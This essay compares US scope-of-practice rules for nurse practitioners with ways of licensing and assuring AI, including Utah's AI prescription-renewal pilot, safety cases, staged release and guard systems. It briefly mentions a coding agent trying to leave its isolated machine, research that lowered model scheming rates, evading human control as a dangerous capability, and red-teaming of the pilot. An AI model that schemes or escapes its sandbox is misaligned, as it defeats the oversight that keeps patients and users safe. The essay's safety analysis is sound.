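People at work are also able to do more than the law permits. A nurse with a prescription pad could write any drug in any dose. Her state limits which acts she may perform, even though nobody has tested her on every patient she might meet. The rules for licensed professionals could therefore be a model for AI systems that may face more situations than anyone can list.

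### One job in two states

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training in diagnosing and treating patients. Each US state sets its own scope of practice for the job, and the rules in Arizona and Texas differ a lot:

| | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | On her own authority, for the patient group she trained in | Under authority that a physician delegates in writing |
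| Prescribing | Drugs within her field, including controlled ones, once the nursing board approves | Only under an agreement with a physician, and the most tightly controlled drugs only in hospitals and hospices |
| Supervision | None required | Monthly meetings and reviews of patients' charts |
| Duty to refer | She must consult or refer when a case is beyond her knowledge and experience | The agreement must include a plan for consultation and referral |
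| Discipline | The nursing board can restrict, suspend or revoke her licence | The same, and the physician can end the agreement |

A nurse practitioner who moves from Phoenix to Houston has the same skills in both cities, but in Houston she needs an agreement with a physician to write prescriptions she wrote alone the week before.

Neither state's rules work like the city taxi's ODD. They limit what a nurse may do and, in Arizona, which group of patients she may treat, but they set no limit such as "no patient with more than four illnesses". The nurse has to notice when a case is too hard for her, so detecting an envelope exit depends largely on her own judgement. A nurse who gets this badly wrong can't easily start again in another state, because boards report serious discipline to a federal data bank that other states' boards can search.

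### A short exam and a long apprenticeship

To become a family nurse practitioner, a student first qualifies as a registered nurse, which requires passing an exam of 85 to 150 questions. She then takes a graduate programme, and national standards revised in 2022 require it to include at least 750 hours of supervised patient care. One of the main certification exams that follow lasts three hours and has 150 questions, of which 135 count towards the score.

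That is a tiny sample of what she may have to deal with. If she answers 100 of the 135 questions correctly, her true score across the whole field could plausibly be from 67% to 81%. Even a perfect score would only show, by the 3/*p* calculation, that she gets fewer than about 2.2% of such questions wrong.

Some states widen a nurse practitioner's independence in stages. In California, she can work without a physician's supervision after three years or 4,600 hours of supervised experience, but only in a setting where at least one physician also practises. After three more years she can open her own practice.

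### Why so small a test is enough

Examiners can learn more about a person from a short exam than its length suggests, because people develop in similar ways. A candidate who can work out a safe dose of a blood thinner has almost certainly also learned to notice that a patient is confused and to recognize that 500 tablets a day must be a misprint, so examiners don't have to check for those abilities. Psychologists have also found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so 135 answers are evidence about topics the exam didn't cover.

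Supervisors also watch her for a long time. At two patients an hour, she sees 1,500 patients in 750 hours, and before that she trained, and usually worked, as a nurse. But if she made no serious errors with those 1,500 patients, that would only show that her error rate was below one in 500. Supervisors feel able to conclude more because they see how she reasons and assume she will reason similarly about the next patient.

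The evidence that professionals recognize their own limits is weaker. Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' assessments of their own competence with outside measures. In 13 of 20 comparisons, they found little, no, or an inverse relationship. Professionals may still be better at spotting a difficult case than at rating themselves overall, but a law that relies on them to refer such cases relies on imperfect judgment.

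Personal liability may also improve care less than people expect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and Studdert, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that a greater risk of being sued was generally not associated with better care. Those studies compared more liability with less, so they don't show how people would behave with none.

### What happened when the boundary moved

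*Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mundinger, Kane, Lenz and colleagues, 2000) reports a randomised trial of nurse practitioners who had the same authority as doctors to prescribe, refer and admit patients. Starting in 1995, researchers in New York assigned 1,316 adults without a regular source of care to a nurse practitioner (806) or a doctor (510).

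After six months, health did not differ significantly between the nurses' patients and the doctors' patients, and neither did test results for those with diabetes or asthma. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower reading was slightly better for the nurses' patients, averaging 82 compared with 85 for the doctors'. Patients rated the doctors slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction.

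Most of the patients were Hispanic women and their average age was 46, so the trial provides little evidence about frail 85-year-olds. It was also too small to compare rates of rare, catastrophic outcomes.

A 2018 Cochrane review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, combined 18 randomised trials. Laurant and colleagues concluded that nurses probably achieve similar or better health outcomes than doctors for a broad range of conditions. The nurses' patients had a 23% lower death rate, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to 3% higher, and the reviewers had low certainty in that result. Nurses also spent longer with each patient than doctors did.

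The results were less favourable in emergency departments. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners with doctors at US veterans' hospitals, using near-random variation in how many nurse practitioners were on duty when patients arrived. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days. But individuals varied so much that if one nurse practitioner and one doctor were picked at random, the nurse practitioner did better 38% of the time. A boundary drawn by profession therefore excludes some people who perform better than some of those it admits.

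Economists have long complained that scope rules also protect existing practitioners from competition. Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Infant deaths are too rare to reveal small differences in care, but a restriction that raises prices needs better evidence of safety than its supporters' assurances. The same suspicion applies when medical boards oppose AI, because although their members know the risks, many also belong to the profession that would lose work.

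### Proposals to license AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argued that device approval suits software with one fixed use but not AI that can do much of a clinician's job. It proposed a licence for such AI, modelled on the clinician's, with tests of competence, supervised use, a defined scope and continuing oversight. Bressman has since repeated the case for licensing in *Health Affairs*, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

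In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law if a state authorised the system and the FDA approved or cleared it. The bill leaves everything else to the state and the FDA, including which drugs the AI could prescribe and who would supervise it. It hadn't become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws didn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions.

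Utah went ahead by agreeing not to enforce certain state requirements, which its AI policy office can suspend for a company that wants to test a product. Officials have also shown the state's medical board four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* describes one based on physician licensure, in which the FDA would evaluate training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would handle ongoing enforcement.

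### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a health technology company, signed a 12-month agreement with Utah in October 2025. Its AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs, which treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The state promised not to enforce its law against unlicensed practice while the company keeps to these terms, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Federal law still applies, so the pilot also depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene.

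A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It sends the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case is complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

Independence widens in three phases, much as it does for California's nurses:

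| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

These are small numbers for a list of about 190 drugs. If doctors found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the error rate could still be 1.2%, and many of the drugs would have come up once or not at all. But the state requires the company to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

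The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

The following month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter terms in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office asked Doctronic to drop flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and to screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. It had said the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests, but it now wanted recent test results on file for several drugs on the list. State slides record one drug removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne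 Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

The office also considered gaps in the AI's information. The prescription database lists what a patient has collected from pharmacies, but not conditions such as a failing kidney or a recent pregnancy. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their medical records, or offer them a free video appointment, without requiring either. It argued that pharmacists in most states already give emergency refills with no more information than this. But it conceded that past records matter most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot mainly covers.

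### The results so far

Utah has published results for the first five months. The figures below apply the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
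| Neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| **AI referred the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's first reviewing doctors accepted 91% of the AI's 720 recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors accepted 97%. The second figure is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could only raise the total. If second doctors had also reviewed the other 655 and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of the 720. This lower figure would reflect disagreement among doctors as much as mistakes by the AI. Utah claims in its slides that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

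Agreement is also a limited measure of safety. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known about it either. The American College of Physicians warned that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

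About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that doctors still had to approve every recommendation, so the pilot hasn't yet tested the AI as an independent prescriber.

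Utah approved three more health pilots that month. One from Nolla Health lets an AI write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

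### Where an AI is easier to license

An examiner can test an AI far more thoroughly than a person. Testing 3,000 cases for each of 190 drugs would take 570,000 cases, too many for any human candidate, but software could finish them quickly. If the AI made no errors, that result would put the error rate below one in 1,000 for each drug, for patients like those in the test. The hard part would be writing realistic cases and grading the answers. Examiners could also give the AI the same patient 100 times, changing one detail each time, to see which details affect its decision.

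An AI model's test result applies to every exact copy of the model, whereas we learn little about a nurse practitioner's classmates when she passes. But the result doesn't apply to an updated model, and a nurse who attends a course is still recognisably the same person. A licence for AI would therefore need rules on updates, like the change plans the FDA approves for medical devices.

### Where the analogy fails

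Copying an AI also copies its mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 nurse practitioners has a 1% chance of not knowing about a dangerous drug interaction. About ten of them won't know, and their patients will be exposed. If a single AI with the same 1% chance replaces them all, there is a 99% chance that every patient is safe and a 1% chance that every patient is exposed. The average harm is the same, but the worst case exposes about 100 times as many patients as the ten nurse practitioners would. However, a mistake that recurs everywhere is easier to notice, and the company can correct it everywhere at once.

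Using several companies' models would spread the risk less than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The more basic difficulty is that a short exam may reveal much less about an AI than about a person. A student who can define a haiku can usually write one, so a teacher may reasonably ask only for the definition. Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that human exams work for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. They asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. But when asked to produce an example of a concept they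 had defined correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time.

Medical exams have a similar weakness. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 to 38 percentage points. The researchers didn't give doctors the altered questions, and some doctors would presumably have done worse too.

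A chat assistant can also know the right answer and fail to get it across to a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The assistants on their own named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same assistants did so in under 35%, no better than those who looked for help in their usual way. Participants often left out important details or didn't follow the advice. A written exam wouldn't reveal this problem in a trainee nurse, but her supervisors would probably notice it during her 750 hours.

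All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, as people do, but that pattern is based on average scores across models. It doesn't show that a model that safely renews blood pressure prescriptions will also recognise a confused patient, a skill examiners take for granted in a nurse. An AI therefore needs testing on each part of its scope, including skills too obvious to put in a human exam.

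Sanctions also work differently. A nurse who fears for her licence can refer a doubtful case to protect herself. Nobody has shown that the threat of revocation affects a deployed model in that way, so a penalty has to influence the company. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a doctor's standard. But Utah's policy office found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who led the malpractice review, said that courts had not yet worked out who is responsible.

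Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is a stronger power than a nursing board has over a nurse. That power is easy to use while a few hundred patients depend on the service. If one AI handled renewals for half a million people, withdrawing it would interrupt all of their prescriptions at once, and the state would first need enough doctors and nurse practitioners to take over.

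## Whether a general system can be judged safe without an envelope

A short exam reveals less about a general AI model than about a nurse, and most of these models have no operating envelope to test them in. Some safety engineers conclude that a general model can't be judged safe until somebody chooses a use for it. Others think that developers can test for the most dangerous abilities regardless of use, that broad training leaves few situations a model can't handle, or that gradual release and monitoring can replace limits chosen in advance.

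### Four factors in the expected harm

These positions are easier to compare if we split the harm from untested use into four factors:

expected harm = *N* × *s* × *f* × *h*

- *N* is the number of uses in a period, such as a week.
- *s* is the share of uses that are new, or novel in the sense given earlier.
- *f* is the share of new uses in which the system fails.
- *h* is the average harm from one such failure.

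Suppose a chat assistant answers 10 million questions about medicines a week, and 1% of them are of a kind its tests didn't cover. If the assistant fails on one in 1,000 of those, and one failure in 100 causes a serious injury, we would expect one serious injury a week (10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01). These figures are invented, and they leave out failures on the kinds of questions the tests did cover.

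Halving any factor halves the harm, so a developer can work on whichever is easiest to change. But the average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An average of one injury a week is about 520 in ten years, which could happen one at a time or in a single disaster.

### Safety in a context of use

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers want to know a system's use first because they can predict the hazards of a single-function system from what it does and where it operates. For a general model, they would have to consider everything people might ask it to do and everywhere they might use it, which is also why Khlaaf called the risk intractable.

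Scores on broad benchmarks don't solve this problem. Raji, Denton and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers were treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability, though the benchmarks were too limited to measure it. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook about a museum, according to TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021). Grover wonders where the museum put everything else, then finds a door labelled "Everything Else" that opens onto the outside world. Like the museum, a benchmark has a finite set of categories, and people will use a general model for things outside them.

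A developer can partly avoid this by sampling real use instead of listing categories. If graders find no serious error in 3,000 conversations picked at random from last month, the average error rate that month was probably below one in 1,000. The developer can make this estimate without first defining an envelope. But graders still need context to recognise an error. For example, they can't judge whether two spoonfuls of syrup is a safe dose without knowing about the medicine and the child.

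*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of York, offers a template for safety cases with parts on ethics, the whole system, models built for one purpose and general-purpose models. The part on the whole system has to show that the system stays safe both inside and outside its defined operating context.

One of their examples is a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can seriously harm these patients. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers penalised large changes during training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, the figure fell to 8%. Nobody could have written this requirement for a general medical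 model without knowing the drug and the patients. These figures compare the model's recommendations with what clinicians did, though, and don't show whether patients would have done better.

There is also little robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes systems safer, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the review into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which highlighted how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

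Knowing the context may also not be enough to judge a system safe. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) reports that general-purpose AI is already used in clinical assistants and in systems that explain an automated car's decisions as it drives. The engineers who build these products know where people will use them, but the development of general models can be too complex for established safety methods. Engineers who use another company's closed model can write better tests for their own setting, but they can't inspect how the model was developed, as they could with an ordinary component.

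### Testing for dangerous capabilities

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for work on safety in a particular context and "upstream" for work on abilities that are worrying in any context, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

A flaw in a general-purpose model can resemble what safety engineers call a common cause failure, a single fault that affects many systems. If users can trick a model into giving bomb-making instructions, every product that uses the model may have the same weakness. The developer can test for it once, without a list of the products.

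Habli and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind used this approach in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose severe risks, such as by significantly helping someone without expertise develop a known biological threat. Reaching a level doesn't by itself cause harm, because the person would also need the intent and the resources. So even this test depends on assumptions about who will use the model, what they intend and what resources they have.

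A success in a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a realistic simulation, it has at least part of the ability, whatever product it is used in. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra provided strong evidence of this kind. If a model fails, the testers may just have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments that developers could use to justify releasing advanced AI. It rates each one on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three.

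In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this literature for treating a model as safe because its developer found no problem with it at release. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers make an engine safe through decisions taken throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence. They want safety cases for AI to also cover decisions about training data and methods.

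This is a fair criticism, but design decisions are weaker evidence for a learned model than for an engine. A developer can remove documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data, but only tests can show how much the model can still work out. Test results may also fall far short of what safety engineers expect. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a rare failure is one in a million demands. A rate of 1% is 10,000 times higher, but the comparison is rough because researchers usually measure scheming in situations designed to provoke it.

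The most extreme harms also complicate the calculation. If *h* includes human extinction and we treat that as infinitely bad, any nonzero chance of it makes the expected harm infinite, so the calculation can't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Feakins and colleagues point to the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate. A regulator would need to put a finite value on the harm, or set a limit on its probability and compare developers on that.

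Testing for dangerous capabilities can reduce *h* if developers act on the results, because it targets the failures that would do the most harm. It does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, so a model that can't help anyone build a weapon may still tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Whether broad training makes fewer situations new

The best-known evidence that broad training helps comes from CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP labelled about 76% of a standard set of photographs correctly, the same as an older type of model trained specifically on that collection. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60% right and the older model 25%.

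But CLIP's training images may have included many sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They trained similar models on web images after filtering out particular styles, and found that a significant part of the models' performance depended on having seen examples in the same style. This suggests that broad training helps mostly by covering more situations, and helps less in situations that are still unlike the training data.

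Driving also offers some support for breadth. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. Training it on route planning, object detection and road mapping together improved its results on all three. EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time and didn't use laser or radar data, so it was far from a replacement for Waymo's existing system. Better average results also don't show how such a model would behave in a flooded street. Habli and colleagues mention ongoing work to put vision-language models in cars, and warn that general models' plausible but false outputs remain an open problem in safety-critical uses.

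Despite their breadth, the newer chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues tested still missed disease more often in some groups of patients. A developer also can't estimate *s* from the training data alone. The data may include thousands of construction zones, but only tests can show whether the car stays out of them. People also use a model with broader abilities in more varied ways. If broad training halves *f*, but people bring the model ten times as many new questions, the expected harm is five times as high. Those people may also get many useful answers, so the higher expected harm alone is no reason to prefer a narrow model.

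### Releasing in stages

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that accepting some failures and recovering from them can be a sensible strategy for new technology when learning through use is acceptable. They don't think the strategy applies directly where a failure would be irreversible or do great damage to society. Staged release therefore works best when failures are visible, tolerable and reversible.

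Visibility matters a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that a use causes a harmful failure, and *v* the share of those failures that somebody notices and reports. By the 3/*p* calculation, a developer needs about 3/(*p* × *v*) uses for a 95% chance of at least one report. The expected number of harmful failures by then is

*p* × 3/(*p* × *v*) = 3/*v*

If every failure gets reported, that is about three failures. If only one in ten does, it is 30, and if one in 1,000 does, it is 3,000. Rarer failures take longer to accumulate, but the number is the same.

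In retinal screening, *v* can be low because a patient with missed retinopathy may notice nothing for years. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, doctors check renewals, so the company doesn't have to wait for patients to complain. A chat assistant's developer could have pharmacists grade a sample of its answers about medicines. This would raise *v* for mistakes that a pharmacist can see in the conversation, but not for those that depend on something the user left out.

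The size of each stage determines how much harm happens while the developer responds. Suppose one use in 100,000 causes a harmful failure and a correction takes ten days. With a million uses a day, about 100 more failures will occur before the correction is ready. With 10,000 uses a day, the expected number is one, but the developer would need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, even if every failure is visible.

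A release can also be impossible to reverse. A company can turn off an assistant on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Withdrawing an agent's access to email doesn't bring back a customer's file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

Where even a single failure would be unacceptable, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using similar methods to detect near misses and other early warnings, such as a coding agent's blocked attempt to leave its isolated machine. The developer would then have to treat the attempt as a reason to stop, even though it did no harm.

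A staged release usually has its own envelope. Utah can widen the limits on Doctronic's pilot as evidence arrives, but it had to choose the initial limits in advance.

### A simple guard around a complex model

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose relying less on the AI model and more on a simpler guard that can override it. Engineers would build the guard by conventional methods, so they could understand it well enough to give strong evidence that it works. They would need that evidence only for a micro-ODD, a small set of conditions in which the guard does one job.

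*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses automatic emergency braking as an example of a guard. It can use a simple radar sensor and well-understood equations for how a car slows down. Its micro-ODD might cover forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Within those limits, the evidence for the braking system doesn't depend on how the car's main learned model interprets camera images.

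A simple guard can also intervene when it shouldn't. If the main system identifies a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the emergency system may detect only an obstruction and brake hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate AI system that would change lanes earlier. Engineers couldn't give strong evidence for that system, but it would only have to make emergency braking less common, not guarantee safety. They also suggest several guards for different conditions, with a selector that turns on the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning, though for a much simpler task than driving.

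A guard helps most if it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those failures. Together they fail once in a million demands. But if 5% of the model's failures have a cause that also defeats the guard, the combined rate is at least one in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. McDermid and colleagues propose using the idea of shared failures to assess how strong AI guardrails are. Shared failures are a particular concern when a developer uses one language model to check another, since models often make the same mistakes.

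For a chat assistant, an ordinary program could check the dose of one children's medicine against a table of maximum doses by weight. The program's micro-ODD would require the assistant to supply the medicine, weight and dose as separate values. The program would catch a dose ten times too high however the parent had phrased the question, but it wouldn't catch a wrong weight or help with questions about other medicines. A payment limit on an agent works in a similar way.

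Broad guards are much weaker because they have to account for context. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a request to rewrite some text could come from somebody writing in a second language or from a student hiding plagiarism, and a guard with access only to the text can't distinguish the two. They also argue that language models fail often because they have no explicit model of the world. Language models have improved a lot since then, but the case for simple guards doesn't depend on that claim, because it holds as long as nobody can show that the model's own failure rate is low enough.

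### Why the failure rate is hardest to know

| Approach | Factor it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each context of use | *s*, by testing the permitted uses | Each new use needs its own evidence |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | *h*, by addressing the worst outcomes | Ordinary mistakes remain |
| Train broadly | *s*, and perhaps *f* | Breadth attracts more varied uses |
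| Release in stages | *N*, until more evidence arrives | Some failures are hidden or irreversible |
| Add a simple guard | *f* for the whole system, or *h* | It works only within its micro-ODD |

A developer can count *N* from its records, estimate *s* roughly with the Good–Turing method, and either estimate *h* from past injuries or cap it by limiting what the system can do. Estimating *f* is harder because it concerns situations unlike any the developer has tested. Once the developer tests one, it is no longer new, and the result may not apply to the rest.

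In the medicine questions example, a failure rate of one in 1,000 gave one serious injury a week. A true rate of one in 100 would give ten a week, and a rate of one in 100,000 would give about one every two years. Before release, the developer might have no good way to tell which of these rates is right, even if it knew the other three factors exactly.

After release, the developer could have graders check 3,000 of the 100,000 new questions the assistant gets each week. If they found no failures, *f* for that week was probably below one in 1,000. This requires the developer to recognise which questions were new and the graders to recognise failures. Several such weeks in a row would be reasonable evidence about the next week, as long as the model and its users stayed much the same.

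The evidence would be much weaker if someone were trying to make the system fail. An attacker looks for new situations in which the model makes mistakes and, after finding one, can repeat it thousands of times before the next sample is graded.
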